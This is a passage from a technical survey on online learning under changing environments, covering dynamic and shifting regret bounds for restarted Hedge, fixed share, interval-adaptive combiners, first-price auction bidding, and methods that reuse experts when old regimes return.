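The learner sees only the slope of the current function plus noise. The slopes of the two functions differ by at most 4δ, so the learner needs on the order of 1/δ² observations to tell them apart. If the block length D is of that order, the learner is still on the wrong side of 1/2 with a constant probability in every round, and each such round adds at least δ/2 to the regret. Substituting for δ shows that D must be of order (T/V)^(2/3) and that the total regret is of order δT, or V^(1/3) T^(2/3). For a million rounds and V = 10, ignoring constants, the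 blocks are about 2,000 rounds long and the functions differ by about 0.02.

Wei, Hong and Lu (2017), in *Tracking the Best Expert in Non-stationary Stochastic Environments*, prove the corresponding lower bound for experts, which holds even when the learner sees every expert's loss. The restart bound therefore has the best possible dependence on T and V.

When V is proportional to T, no learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T. Suppose a fair coin decides in each round which of two experts has loss 1/2 + c/2 and which has loss 1/2 − c/2. The losses change by c in about half of the rounds, so V is about cT/2. The learner can't predict the coin, so its expected loss is 1/2 per round, c/2 more than the better expert's. The expected dynamic regret is therefore also about cT/2. Besbes and colleagues make the same argument with two parabolas whose minima are a distance C apart,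 which gives a regret of at least C²/4 per round. If V grows more slowly than T, the restart bound divided by T goes to zero.

At the other extreme, restarts are unnecessary when V is below about √(ln N / (32T)), because the best K then reaches T. For ten experts and a million rounds, this threshold is about 0.0003.

### Fixed share and constant step sizes

Fixed share reaches the same rate without resetting its weights. Its shifting bound holds against every sequence of experts, including one that follows a single expert for D rounds, then possibly another for the next D, and so on. This sequence has S = T/D segments, and by the block argument above its loss exceeds that of the best expert in every round by at most 2DV in total. With the shifting bound of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, this gives

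dynamic regret ≤ T √(ln(eND) / (2D)) + 2DV.

The blocks appear only in the proof, though the learner uses their length D to set its sharing rate to about 1/D. The regret bound is the one for restarted Hedge with ln(eND) in place of ln N. For ten experts, a million rounds and V = 10, the best D is about 1,500 and the bound is 89,400, compared with 53,800 for restarts. The larger logarithm comes from allowing the learner to switch experts at any time, which helps little under steady drift because no particular moment is a good one to switch.

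The comparison changes when the drift comes in a few jumps. Two experts that swap losses of 0 and 1 ten times also use up a budget of V = 10. When both algorithms are tuned for ten switches, fixed share has a regret bound of about 8,700 and restarted Hedge has one of about 33,900. V measures the amount of change but not its timing, so a guarantee that depends only on V must cover the worst timing.

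Gradient descent, which moves a point against the slope of each new loss, can also work without restarts. *Online Companion* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) proves that a constant step size proportional to (V/T)^(1/3) gives regret of order V^(1/3) T^(2/3).

The usual step sizes fail, even though they are optimal against a fixed decision. In one example from the companion, the loss is (x − 1)² for the first half of the rounds and x² for the second, and the step size in round t is C/t. The learner starts at 1 and stays there while 1 is optimal. After the change, its steps are so small that it stays at least a fixed distance from 0, and its regret is proportional to T although V is only 5. A constant step size of C/√T also fails when the minimum moves back and forth about every √T/(2C) rounds. The learner is always more than 0.13 away from the minimum, and its regret exceeds 1.8% of T, although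 V is of order √T.

### How noise, drift and the number of changes interact

Wei and colleagues add a third quantity, Λ, the variance of the losses summed over all rounds and experts. For two experts with fair coin flips over a million rounds, Λ is 500,000. They also write Γ for the number of stretches during which the loss distribution stays the same. Their results differ between full information, where the learner sees every expert's loss, and bandit feedback, where it sees only the loss of the expert it followed. Leaving out constants, logarithms and factors that depend on N, the best possible rates are:

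| Feedback | Γ stretches | Drift of at most V |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | √(ΓΛ) + Γ | (ΛVT)^(1/3) + V |
| Bandit | √(ΓT) | (ΛVT)^(1/3) + √(VT) |

With Γ = 2, V = Λ = 1 and a million rounds, the full-information rates are about 3 and 100, and the bandit rates are about 1,400 and 1,100.

Without noise, a learner with full information can follow the expert that was best in the previous round. That expert's loss in the current round exceeds the best expert's by at most twice the latest change in the losses, so the dynamic regret is at most 2V plus the loss of the first round. The V^(1/3) T^(2/3) rate therefore comes from noise, because the learner has to average over many rounds to detect a small difference between experts, and the losses change during those rounds.

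The lower bound for drift shows how regret depends on Λ. An adversary spreads the noise evenly, with variance σ² = Λ/T per round, and divides the rounds into blocks of B rounds. In each block one expert is better by ε = VB/T. A learner needs on the order of σ²/ε² rounds to identify it, and setting B equal to this number gives B of order (ΛT/V²)^(1/3). The regret is then of order εT = VB, or (ΛVT)^(1/3). Because this rate grows with the cube root of Λ, cutting the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of ten reduces it by a factor of about 4.6.

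The algorithm that matches this bound also restarts, and when the noise is large enough it does so every (ΛT/V²)^(1/3) rounds. Between restarts it uses a form of gradient descent that treats the previous round's losses as a prediction of the next round's, so its regret is small when consecutive losses are similar. It requires V and Λ as inputs.

Under bandit feedback, even a noiseless environment with one change is difficult. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the first option always has loss 1/2, and the second has loss 1 but may drop to 0 at some point. The learner can detect a drop only by trying the second option, and each try before the drop adds 1/2 more loss than choosing the first option would.

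If the learner would try the second option at least √B/2 times on average over a stretch of B rounds with no change, the adversary changes nothing, and the learner's expected regret is at least √B/4. Otherwise the stretch contains a window of √B rounds in which the learner most likely never tries that option. The adversary puts the drop at the start of that window, and the expected regret is also at least √B/4. For a million rounds this bound is 250, while a learner with full information would have regret of at most 1, with at most 1/2 from the first round and 1/2 from the drop.

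### Pricing and bidding

Other work measures how far the best decision moves instead of how much the losses change. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Learning and Earning with One-Point Feedback under Nonstationarity*, study a seller who sets prices and observes only the resulting revenue. Their variation budget limits the total distance the best price moves, and their method periodically restarts a gradient-based learner. This measure works because they assume a smooth revenue curve with its peak inside the allowed range. If the slope changes at a rate of at most L, a price at distance d from the best one earns at most Ld²/2 less. Without smoothness, the losses can change a lot even when the best decision moves only slightly.

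This problem arises in first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. *Learning to Bid in Non-Stationary Repeated First-Price Auctions* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) studies a bidder for online advertising space. In each round the bidder knows the value v of the advertisement, submits a bid b, and then learns the highest rival bid m. The reward is v − b if b is at least m, and 0 otherwise. The bidder can then compute the reward of every possible bid, and so can treat a grid of bids as experts with full information.

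A bid slightly above the rival bid m wins for slightly more than necessary, but a bid slightly below it loses the auction, so a small change in m can change the reward a lot. For example, if the item's value v is always 1 and m alternates between 0 and a tiny ε, the reward of a zero bid changes by 1 every round, and the variation of the reward functions is T − 1. Hu and colleagues therefore define V as the total movement of m, which is only (T − 1)ε here.

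The transfer argument shows that restarted Hedge has dynamic regret of order T^(2/3) (V + value variation)^(1/3), where the value variation is the total movement of v. The value variation appears because a fixed bid can exceed v when the value falls. The paper's proposition gives an exponent of 1/3 for the restart period, but its calculation requires 2/3.

To remove this term, Hu and colleagues replace each fixed bid τ with the rule of bidding the smaller of τ and v. Let τ be the largest value of m, the highest rival bid, in a block. The rule wins whenever winning is worthwhile, and in each round it earns at most τ − m less than the best bid. This difference is no more than the movement of m within the block, so the shortfall over a block of K rounds is at most KVⱼ, however much v fluctuates.

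The second improvement comes from a smaller bound on the static regret. Hu and colleagues use a relative of Hedge that multiplies each weight by 1 + η(r − r*), where r is the expert's reward and r* is the best reward that any bid could have earned in that round. Its static regret is of order √(ln N × the best expert's summed squared shortfall), plus a logarithmic term. Each shortfall is at most 1, so its square is no larger than the shortfall, and the sum of squares is at most KVⱼ. Since √(KVⱼ ln N) is at most KVⱼ + ln N, the static regret is at most of the order of the drift term plus a logarithm. Summing over the blocks gives KV + T/K, up to logarithms, so restarting every √(T/V) rounds gives dynamic regret of order √(TV). For a million rounds and V = 10, this is about 3,200 before constants and logarithms, compared with about 21,500 for T^(2/3) V^(1/3).

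A bidder cannot achieve the rate of order V that is possible when expert losses are noiseless and vary little. If m rises steadily from 0 to 1 while v = 1, a bidder who always repeats the previous round's best bid will bid slightly too low and lose every auction, even though V is only 1.

Hu and colleagues prove that every bidder has regret of at least √(TV)/16 in the worst case. In their construction, the rival bid jumps from 0 to 1/H at a random moment in a batch of H rounds. A bidder who stays at 0 loses a reward of almost 1 at the jump, and one who bids 1/H overpays by 1/H in every round before it. The second bidder loses about 1/2 per batch on average, and no strategy has a smaller expected loss. The next batch reverses the jump, and the budget V allows batches as short as about √(T/V) rounds.

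If the rival bid changes only L times, a version that restarts whenever it observes a change has regret of order L, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the size of the changes. In simulations with 12,000 auctions against 20 rivals who spread a limited budget over time, the methods of Hu and colleagues earned more than plain Hedge. The methods' advantage over Hedge was larger when the rivals' budgets were too small to buy every advertisement, which kept the rival bids low and slow to change.

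## What can be done when the number and timing of changes are unknown?

Suppose a learner with ten experts and a million rounds sets the restart period K, the sharing rate α and the learning rate η for 250 segments, but the true number S may differ. The table compares the resulting bounds on shifting regret with the bounds for settings tuned to S.

| Actual segments | Restarts, set for 250 | Restarts, set correctly | Fixed share, set for 250 | Fixed share, set correctly |
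|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 69,100 | 45,300 | 22,300 | 13,000 |
| 250 | 98,900 | 98,900 | 38,000 | 38,000 |
| 2,500 | 396,800 | 213,300 | 194,900 | 107,800 |

With 2,500 segments, most of the excess in fixed share's bound comes from the wrong η. With the right η and the wrong α, the bound would be 115,600. For losses in [0,1], a method that finds α but leaves η to the user therefore removes only the smaller part of the excess. Resetting the weights whenever a drift detector fires avoids choosing K, but the user must then choose the detector's threshold.

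### A second layer of weights

A learner can run several copies of fixed share with different settings and combine them with Hedge. For example, it could run twenty copies, with α and η set for S = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 524,288. Each copy's loss lies between 0 and 1, so Hedge can treat the copies as experts. By Hedge's static bound, combining them adds at most √(T ln 20 / 2) to the regret of the best copy, or about 1,224 when T = 1,000,000.

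For 25, 250 and 2,500 segments, the combined bounds are about 14,300, 39,200 and 109,500, at most 10% above the bounds for the correct settings. The learner needs only 220 weights, and it doesn't need to know η because each copy has its own. The same method works for restarts. With periods of 1, 2, 4 and so on, the bound for 250 segments is about 100,200 instead of 98,900.

This learner still needs T as an input, and its guarantee covers only the whole sequence. Because the top layer is plain Hedge, a copy suited to few changes can build up a large lead during a long stretch with few changes. When changes become frequent, a faster copy has to make up that lead before Hedge gives it much weight.

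Bousquet avoids the grid in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms* by placing a prior on α, which is the probability of a switch in the Bayesian reading of fixed share. When α is unknown, the number of past switches in a sequence of experts is evidence about its value. The learner therefore groups the sequences by current expert and number of switches so far, k, and keeps one weight per group. With a uniform prior on α, a group with k switches after t rounds switches next with probability (k + 1)/(t + 1).

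A prior that favours values of α near 0 and 1 changes this probability to (k + ½)/t. Under mix loss, the learner then loses at most ln 2 + ½ ln(T − 1) more than the bound for the best fixed α. For a million rounds, this extra loss is at most 7.6, while the bound is about 2,860 with 250 segments. Bousquet states the same extra loss for the uniform prior, but the calculation omits a factor of 1/T. For a sequence without switches, the uniform prior adds ln T, which is 13.8 for a million rounds.

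Covering every possible value of k takes a growing amount of memory, because the number of values increases by one per round. With ten experts, that means ten million weights by round 1,000,000. A grid of twenty sharing rates needs only 200 expert weights. It adds at most ln 20 ≈ 3 to the regret, plus 0.07 per switch for the gaps between grid points. With 249 switches, the grid adds about 20, compared with 7.6 for covering every k.

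### A sharing rate that falls over time

Another remedy needs no extra weights at all. Mourtada and Maillard (2017), in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, set the sharing rate in round t to α(t) = 1/t. The proof for fixed share carries over. A switch in round t adds ln(N/α(t)) = ln N + ln t to C, the quantity that the bound divides by η. A round without a switch adds at most ln(1/(1 − 1/t)) = ln t − ln(t − 1), and these terms telescope to at most ln T. If the switches come in rounds t₂, …, t_S, then

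C ≤ S ln N + ln t₂ + … + ln t_S + ln T ≤ S (ln N + ln T).

This holds for every S and T at once. For 250 equal segments in a million rounds, C is at most 3,783, compared with 2,891 for the best constant rate. The bound is larger because each switch contributes the logarithm of its own round number, whereas with a tuned rate it contributes about 1 + ln(T/S).

Mourtada and Maillard assume a loss such as the logarithmic score or squared error on a bounded range. The loss then determines η, so nothing needs tuning. For squared error between 0 and 1, η is 1/2, and the shifting regret in the example is at most about 7,600. For general losses in [0,1], the right η still depends on S. With that η, the bound is 43,500 instead of 38,000, and with a wrong one it can be far larger. Mourtada and Maillard expect that a learning rate that varies over time would solve this problem, but they leave it to later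 work.

Their method also handles experts that join late, such as a model retrained after a suspected change. An expert has zero weight until it arrives, when the learner assigns its starting weight. Let M be the number of experts at the end. A switch to an expert that has just joined adds only ln M to C, because its arrival already marks the time of the switch. A switch to an older expert adds up to ln M + ln T. If the best expert after each of the 249 switches were a model that had just joined, C would be at most about 1,400.

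### Covering every interval with blocks

For bounded losses, fixed share's regret bound on an interval is good only if the interval's length is close to the one for which the learner chose the learning rate η. A learner who wants low regret on every interval therefore needs several learning rates at once.

*Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) calls a learner strongly adaptive if its regret on every interval of L rounds matches the best possible for L rounds, up to a power of ln T. This is stricter than requiring a single bound for all intervals. According to the textbook *Online Learning* (2019), such a bound must be of order at least √T, so it guarantees nothing on short intervals.

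A direct way to make a learner strongly adaptive is to run one copy of Hedge on every interval, each with the learning rate for its length. A million rounds contain about 5 × 10¹¹ intervals, and *Adaptive Regret for Bandits Made Possible* (2024) notes that over T rounds the learner would have to update on the order of T copies in every round. Daniely and colleagues keep only the intervals whose length is a power of two and whose first round is a multiple of that length. Exactly one interval of each such length up to t contains round t, so the learner runs 20 copies in round 1,000,000.

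These blocks are enough because they can tile any interval. For example, rounds 501 to 1,000 split into blocks of 1, 2, 8, 256, 128, 64, 32, 8 and 1 rounds. In general, the block lengths at least double up to some point and at least halve after it. If the regret on a block of length ℓ is at most c√ℓ, the bounds in the increasing run and in the decreasing run each sum to at most 3.42 times the bound for that run's longest block. In an interval of L rounds, these two longest blocks together have at most L rounds, so the total regret is at most 4.83 c√L. For rounds 501 to 1,000, the block bounds sum to 50.0 c, compared with 22.4 c for a copy that starts exactly at round 501.

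On a block of length ℓ, the learner's regret against an expert is the sum of two parts. The first is the regret of the block's own copy of Hedge against that expert, which is at most √(ℓ ln N / 2). The second is the learner's loss minus that copy's loss, which depends on how the learner combines the running copies.

Daniely and colleagues give the copy on a block of length ℓ a starting weight of η = 1/√ℓ (1/2 for the shortest blocks). After each round they multiply its weight by 1 + ηr, where r is the learner's loss minus the copy's loss. Because the learner's loss is the weighted average of the copies' losses, these updates don't change the sum of the ratios of each copy's weight to its starting weight. The sum grows only when new copies start. By round t it is at most t(log₂ t + 1), so each ratio is also at most that large.

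Since ln(1 + x) ≥ x − x² for x ≥ −1/2, the learner's regret against the copy is at most √ℓ (1 + ln(t(log₂ t + 1))). At round 1,000,000 this is about 17.9√ℓ. The learner doesn't need to know S, T, or the interval, and every learning rate is determined by the length of a block.

The guarantee requires the learner to see every expert's loss. Daniely and colleagues prove that a learner who sees only the loss of its own choice can't guarantee regret of order L^(1−ε) on every interval of length L, for any ε > 0, even up to logarithmic factors in T. *Adaptive Regret for Bandits Made Possible* shows that regret of order √L, up to logarithmic factors, is possible if the learner observes the losses of two choices per round.

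### Combiners without a learning rate

The copies are sleeping experts, awake only during their own blocks, so the combiner has to compete with experts that are awake for anything from one round to hundreds of thousands. Luo and Schapire (2015), in *Achieving All with No Parameters*, designed AdaNormalHedge, which has no learning rate. For each expert it stores two numbers: R, the learner's total regret against that expert, and C, the sum of the absolute values of the regret in each round. (This C is unrelated to the C in the fixed-share bound.) The expert's weight is proportional to its starting weight times

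½ [Φ(R + 1, C + 1) − Φ(R − 1, C + 1)], where Φ(R, C) = exp(max(R, 0)² / (3C)).

An expert with R = 20 and C = 100 gets about 300 times the weight of one with R = 0 and the same C. An expert whose total loss exceeds the learner's by at least 1 gets zero weight. The ratio R²/C takes the place of a learning rate, because a regret of 20 is strong evidence in an expert's favor after 100 rounds but weak evidence after 100,000.

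If an expert has starting weight q, the regret against it is at most √(3C (ln(1/q) + ln B + 1)), where B is at most 5/2 + (3/2) ln(1 + T). For ten experts with equal starting weights and a million rounds, this bound is about 4,400 in the worst case, C = T, which is about four times Hedge's tuned bound. But C can be much smaller than T. If losses are independent across rounds and one expert's expected loss is at least 0.1 lower than every other's, the expected regret in the same example is at most about 190.

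To cover every interval, Luo and Schapire add a new copy of each expert in every round, as in Follow the Leading History. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023) describes this construction with starting weights proportional to 1/s² for the copies added in round s. Under mix loss, all copies of one expert can be combined into a single weight. Here each copy has its own R and C, so the learner has to store both for every copy, and the total computation over T rounds grows like NT².

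Jun, Orabona and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning for Changing Environments using Coin Betting*, return to the power-of-two blocks and improve the combiner. Imagine one gambler per copy, who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the copy will do better than the learner. In each round the gambler stakes a fraction β of the current wealth, which multiplies the wealth by 1 + βg, where g is the learner's loss minus the copy's loss. The fraction β is the sum of the past values of g divided by the number of rounds that the copy has been awake. The learner weights each copy by its starting weight times the gambler's stake, and ignores copies whose β is not positive. (For those copies, g counts only when it is positive.)

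The learner's loss is at most the weighted average of the copies' losses, so the gamblers can't gain money as a group. If each gambler's wealth counts in proportion to the copy's starting weight q, the total never exceeds 1, and no gambler can hold more than 1/q. A gambler whose values of g add up to R over ℓ rounds holds at least exp(R²/(2ℓ)) / (4.82√ℓ). Combining the two limits gives

R ≤ √(2ℓ (ln(1/q) + ½ ln ℓ + 1.6)).

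Jun and colleagues bound this by √(ℓ(7 ln t + 5)) for a block that ends in round t, using starting weights that fall slightly faster than the inverse square of the block's first round. At round 1,000,000 the bound is 10.1√ℓ, compared with 17.9√ℓ for the earlier combiner. *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) uses the same blocks with Squint, a weighting rule that averages over many learning rates.

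Jun and colleagues compare the methods by their shifting regret and total running time, leaving out constant factors:

| Method | Shifting regret | Work over T rounds | Needs S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share, tuned | √(ST (ln N + ln T)) | NT | yes |
| Fixed share, S unknown | S √(T (ln N + ln T)) | NT | no |
| AdaNormalHedge, one copy per start | √(ST (ln N + ln T)) | NT² | no |
| Daniely and colleagues, with Hedge | √(ST (ln N + ln² T)) | NT ln T | no |
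| Coin betting on blocks | √(ST (ln N + ln T)) | NT ln T | no |

The omitted constants are large. For ten experts and an interval of 4,000 rounds that ends at round 1,000,000, the blocks with Hedge copies and the coin-betting combiner guarantee a regret of at most about 3,400, although no learner can lose more than 4,000 on the interval. AdaNormalHedge with a copy for every starting round guarantees at most about 640, because it doesn't have to tile the interval. Fixed share tuned to this length guarantees at most 152.

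The same holds for the sum over many segments. For 250 equal segments, AdaNormalHedge's interval bounds add up to about 156,000, while the grid of twenty fixed-share copies has a bound of 39,200. A forecaster who knows T and cares only about total loss therefore gets a better guarantee from the grid. Interval methods are useful when poor performance during a short stretch is harmful in itself, or when T is unknown.

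### Restarting at every period at once

*Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Aggarwal, 2026) applies the grid of restart periods to a learner who chooses a point from a bounded convex set of diameter D. After each round, the learner sees only a noisy slope of the loss at the chosen point. The noise is heavy-tailed, so rare errors can be large enough to make the variance infinite. The method only requires that, for some p between 1 and 2, the average of the p-th power of the error's size is finite.

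Each copy runs AdaGrad, a form of gradient descent whose steps shrink as the sum of squared slopes grows. One copy restarts every round, another every two rounds, another every four, and so on, so a million rounds require 21 copies. The comparator may move in every round, and Λ is 1 plus the total distance it travels, measured in diameters.

For slopes of size at most G and no noise, a block of K rounds adds regret of order GD√K, and so does each of the Λ diameters that the comparator travels. Over T/K blocks, the total is of order GD(T/√K + Λ√K). This is smallest when K is about T/Λ, which gives a total of order GD√(TΛ). Restarted Hedge does worse because the old expert's lead can add K/2 to its regret after a switch. Gradient descent avoids this because it stops at the edge of the set and can turn back at once.

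Noise changes √K to K^(1/p), because the largest error in a block dominates the rest. The best K is still about T/Λ, so the same set of periods works for every p. The noise adds regret of order σD T^(1/p) Λ^((p−1)/p), where σ measures the size of the noise. For T = 1,000,000, Λ = 100 and p = 3/2, this is about 46,400 σD, compared with 100,000 σD from analyzing the whole sequence at once. Aggarwal proves that no learner, even one that knows G, σ, p and Λ, can improve on the order of the combined bound.

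The combiner can't fix η in advance, because a single observed slope can be arbitrarily large. It therefore uses AdaHedge, a version of Hedge that sets η from the accumulated gap between the weighted-average loss and the mix loss. Copies with longer periods get larger starting weights. The right copy is about log₂ Λ places from the one with the longest period, so finding it adds a term to the regret bound that grows with ln ln Λ and not with T. The learner still needs T to choose the set of periods. Restarting the whole method on stretches of doubling length removes this requirement and multiplies the bound by at most 3.42.

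*Parameter-Free Interval-Dynamic Regret under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Aggarwal, 2026) extends the guarantee to every interval, under a somewhat stronger assumption about the noise. The combiner now treats each pairing of a power-of-two window with a restart period no longer than the window as a sleeping expert. Over a million rounds, up to 231 pairs are awake in any round, but they share only 21 copies of AdaGrad, because all the shorter periods also restart whenever a window starts.

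On an interval of n rounds, the bound has the same form as before, with n in place of T and Λ + ln²(2T) in place of Λ. For a million rounds, ln²(2T) is about 210. The addition matters little if the comparator moves a lot. With Λ = 100, it multiplies the noise-free part of the bound by about 1.8, apart from the constant in front. A learner who knows G, σ and p can replace ln²(2T) with 1 + ln(T/n), which is 6.5 for an interval of 4,000 rounds out of a million.

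### One projection per round

Copies of gradient descent may need a projection step that copies of Hedge don't. A gradient step can leave the allowed set, and the learner then has to move the copy back to the nearest allowed point. For a ball this only means rescaling a vector, but for a complicated set it means solving an optimisation problem, which can take most of the running time. With one projection per copy, the learner makes about 20 projections per round when there are a million rounds. Earlier methods that handle a moving comparator on every interval need on the order of log² T projections per round, or about 400.

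*Efficient Methods for Non-stationary Online Learning* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reduces both numbers to one. The copies choose points in a ball that contains the allowed set. Projecting onto the ball takes little computation, and the learner projects only the copies' weighted average onto the allowed set. A modified loss penalises points outside the set, so choosing them gives the copies no advantage. Computing this loss also requires a projection, so the method works only if all copies share one slope and one loss value per round. Zhao and colleagues had to redesign several algorithms to meet this condition.

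The reduction does not change the order of the regret bounds. Aggarwal shows that it also applies to the restarted copies of AdaGrad for the whole sequence. The learner still updates every copy in every round, so the remaining arithmetic grows with log T. For copies of Hedge over ten experts, the reduction saves nothing, because normalising the weights already keeps them in the allowed set.

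## What is gained when old regimes return or losses are small?

Fixed share and restarts treat every change as a move to an expert that has never done well before. Under fixed share, identifying the new expert at each switch adds ln N to C, the quantity that the regret bound divides by η, even if that expert was best a week earlier. With ten experts, ln N is only 2.3, so there is little to save, but with 20,000 experts it is 9.9.

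In 2000, Yoav Freund asked whether a learner can do better when the best expert moves back and forth among only m of the N experts and the learner does not know in advance which m. The learner should have to identify those experts once, and after that each switch should add only about ln m to the regret.

### Counting the bits

Freund's target comes from a link between regret and code length. If b bits can describe a sequence of experts, a learner that runs Hedge over whole sequences can give that sequence a starting weight of 2^(−b). Under mix loss with η = 1, the learner's regret against the sequence is then at most b ln 2.

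The main experiment of Bousquet and Warmuth has N = 20,000 experts and seven segments of 200 rounds each. Only three experts are ever best, in the order 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2. Describing this comparator takes the following numbers of bits:

| What the code specifies | Any expert in each segment | Pool of three |
|---|---|---|
| The pool | – | 40.3 |
| The rounds of the six switches | 53.2 | 53.2 |
| The expert in each segment | 100.0 | 7.6 |
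| Total | 153.2 | 101.1 |

Once the pool is known, the first segment takes log₂ 3 bits and every later one takes a single bit, because the comparator must move to one of the two other experts. In natural logarithms the general count is

ln C(N, m) + ln C(T − 1, S − 1) + ln m + (S − 1) ln(m − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For the experiment this gives 70, compared with 106 without the pool.

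Knowing the pool doesn't reduce the part of C that encodes the switch times. In the earlier example with a million rounds, ten experts and 250 segments, even a pool of two experts would lower C only from about 2,860 to 2,320.

Freund also proposed an algorithm that achieves the regret bound given by the counting argument. It runs fixed share on every possible pool of experts and combines the runs with Hedge. Choosing three experts from 20,000 gives 1.3 × 10¹² pools, so the method is impractical.

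### Mixing in old weight vectors

Bousquet and Warmuth's solution changes only the share step. Where fixed share mixes in equal weights, their simplest scheme mixes in the average of all past weight vectors:

w(t+1) = (1 − α) v(t) + α × average of v(0), …, v(t−1),

where v(t) holds the weights after round t's loss step and v(0) is the vector of equal weights. The learner has to store only the running average and the current weights, or 2N numbers.

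An expert that was best for a long time holds nearly all the weight in many of the old vectors, so their average gives it a large weight. In the experiment, expert 1 becomes the best again in round 401, after holding most of the weight for more than half of the first 400 rounds. The mixing step therefore gives it more than α/2 in each round, about 10,000 times the α/20,000 that fixed share gives it.

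The best expert's mean squared error is 0.0075 and the others' is 0.083. Bousquet and Warmuth use η = 2 in the loss step, which squared error allows with a slightly different way of combining forecasts. The best expert's weight then grows relative to each other expert's by a factor of about 1.16 per round on average, so the head start saves about 60 rounds of a 200-round segment.

The measured losses follow this pattern. Fixed share's loss jumps by about the same amount at every switch, while mixing's loss jumps less when an old expert returns. When the best expert cycles three times through a pool of ten, fixed share does slightly better on the first pass, when every expert is new. Mixing does better on the later passes, even though each returning expert has been away for 1,800 rounds.

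In another experiment, expert 1 is best for 200 rounds, then expert 2 for 50, and the two keep alternating. Fixed share does worse than plain Hedge because 50 rounds are too few for expert 2 to regain its weight. Under mixing, expert 2 starts each of its segments with more weight than it had at the start of the previous one, and after five segments it recovers within its segment.

Most of these results come from a second scheme, which gives the vector from round q a share proportional to 1/(t − q), so recent vectors count more. Its exact version must store every past vector, which means 28 million weights after 1,400 rounds with 20,000 experts. Grouping old vectors into blocks whose lengths are powers of two reduces this to at most 21 vectors but slightly loosens the bound. The simple average performed essentially as well in the experiments.

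### How much a return adds to the bound

For the simple average, Bousquet and Warmuth prove a bound with

C = m ln N + (T − 1) H((S − 1)/(T − 1)) + (S − 1) ln(T − 1),

where H is again the binary entropy. Each of the m experts now adds ln N only once, but each switch adds an extra ln(T − 1). The bound in effect includes the time of each switch twice, once for leaving the current expert and once for finding an old vector in which the new expert had a high weight. Koolen and de Rooij describe the method as beneficial when N is large and m is small. In the experiment with 20,000 experts, C is 112, which is slightly more than fixed share's 108, although mixing has the lower loss.

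Robinson and Herbster (2021), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory*, reduce this double counting. Their learner stores a memory vector r, which starts with equal weights and slowly absorbs the current ones:

w(t+1) = (1 − α) v(t) + α r(t)

r(t+1) = (1 − θ) r(t) + θ v(t).

The weight of old vectors in r shrinks by a factor of 1 − θ each round. Suppose the comparator returns in round t + 1 to expert i, which it last followed in round q. The memory still gives that expert a weight of at least θ (1 − θ)^(t−q−1) vᵢ(q). In the proof, the logarithm of vᵢ(q) cancels the one left over from the end of the expert's previous segment, leaving ln(1/α) + ln(1/θ) for the return and ln(1/(1 − θ)) for each round of waiting.

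An expert that is new to the comparator gets its weight from what remains of the equal weights in r. It adds ln N but no ln(1/θ). With R = S − m returns and the best θ, the total is

C = m ln N + (T − 1) H((S − 1)/(T − 1)) + (m − 1)(T − 2) H(R/((m − 1)(T − 2))).

If no expert ever returns, the best θ is 0 and the method is exactly fixed share.

The table compares the resulting values of C. The settings with 500,000 experts, 4,000 rounds and 41 segments come from Robinson and Herbster's comparison.

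| Bound | N = 20,000, T = 1,400, S = 7, m = 3 | N = 500,000, m = 10 | N = 500,000, m = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freund's count | 70 | 428 | 678 |
| Fixed share | 108 | 762 | 762 |
| Mixing, simple average | 112 | 687 | 949 |
| Best bound before 2021 | 110 | 648 | 879 |
| Robinson and Herbster | 99 | 605 | 731 |

The best earlier bound is for a 2012 algorithm by Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth, which uses sleeping experts. Robinson and Herbster show that their own sharing rule produces the same weights as that algorithm, so their improvement over it is in the proof. Both methods take constant time per expert in each round, which makes them faster than the exact version of Bousquet and Warmuth's second scheme, which has to go through all past vectors.

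Memory gives a better guarantee than fixed share when N exceeds about e(m − 1)(T − 2)/R, which is roughly 1,900 for the first setting in the table. For a million rounds, 250 segments and a pool of two, the threshold is about 11,000 experts. With only ten experts in that setting, the memory bound would be about 4,600, compared with 2,891 for fixed share.

For general losses in [0,1] the advantage is smaller, because the regret bound is √(TC/2), and lowering C from 762 to 605 lowers it by only 11%. *Equipping Experts/Bandits with Long-term Memory* (2019) gives the order of such guarantees as √(T (S ln(mT/S) + m ln(N/m))). It also shows how to get a similar guarantee from any algorithm with an ordinary shifting bound, although Robinson and Herbster note that the result is slightly weaker than Bousquet and Warmuth's.

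Robinson and Herbster also give a projection version, in which expert i's weight may never fall below α rᵢ(t). It has the same regret bound and, given the same starting weights and floors, moves less weight than sharing does. This matters for an investor whose experts are stocks, since changing the weights requires trades, which have transaction costs. Both versions need S, m and T to set α and θ.

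### Storing the data of an old regime

When the experts are trained models, an old expert may no longer exist when its regime returns, because the model has since adapted to newer data. To reuse old experts, the learner has to store the models or the data to rebuild them. *Continuous Evolution Pool* (2025) keeps one forecaster for each concept (data-generating process) that recurs. If each forecaster has regret of at most c√n after n rounds on its own concept, the total regret for m concepts over T rounds is at most c√(mT). This bound assumes that the learner nearly always recognises the current concept.

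The paper compares this with a single model that forgets, whose regret is proportional to T. That comparison is fair only if the segments stay short as T grows. A model that starts over in each of S segments, with the same guarantee, has regret of at most c√(ST). With 250 segments and four concepts, storing the forecasters lowers the bound by a factor of about 8.

MICE, the method in *Recall or Relearn?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), stores data instead of models. It uses a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance to predict labels for new table rows from a set of labelled example rows. The network's parameters stay fixed, so each stored set of example rows acts as a separate expert. Data arrive in batches of 100 rows, and the labels for each batch arrive one batch later.

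MICE closes a segment when a statistical test finds that the error rate has risen. It merges the segment into a stored set if predicting the segment from that set gives an error rate at most two percentage points higher than predicting it from the segment's own rows. Otherwise the segment becomes a new expert. The pool holds at most 12 experts with up to 1,000 rows each.

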